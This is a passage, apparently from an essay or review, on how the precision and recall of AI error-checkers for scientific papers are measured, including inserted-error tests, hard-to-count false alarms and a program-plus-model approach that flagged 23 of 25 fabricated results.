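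The precision results come from a different model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest recall when the researchers chose it. An expert reviewed whether the errors it reported were real. The 99% result for Codex 5.6 Sol therefore has no matching measure of false alarms, so we can't tell how much of an editor's time that model would waste on sound papers. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) makes the general point that a checker can reach any recall by objecting more often.

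Precision and recall usually need separate tests. To estimate precision, *To Err Is Human* (2025) had people review 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers. To estimate recall, the researchers inserted 90 errors into 15 papers and counted how many the checker found. Recall is hard to measure any other way because nobody knows all the errors in a published paper. But inserted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones authors make.

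False alarms are also hard to count, because material that researchers believe is correct may contain real errors. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, some apparent false alarms were valid objections to items the researchers had intended to be error-free.

That work also suggests dividing the checking between a program and a model. A program compared the numbers in scientific reports with the results files and logs and flagged every inconsistency, but it could not detect a fabricated result that appeared in all three places. A language model flagged 23 of 25 such fabrications and gave a sound explanation for 21. The researchers assessed the explanations after seeing the results, so the 21 is weaker evidence than the 23.
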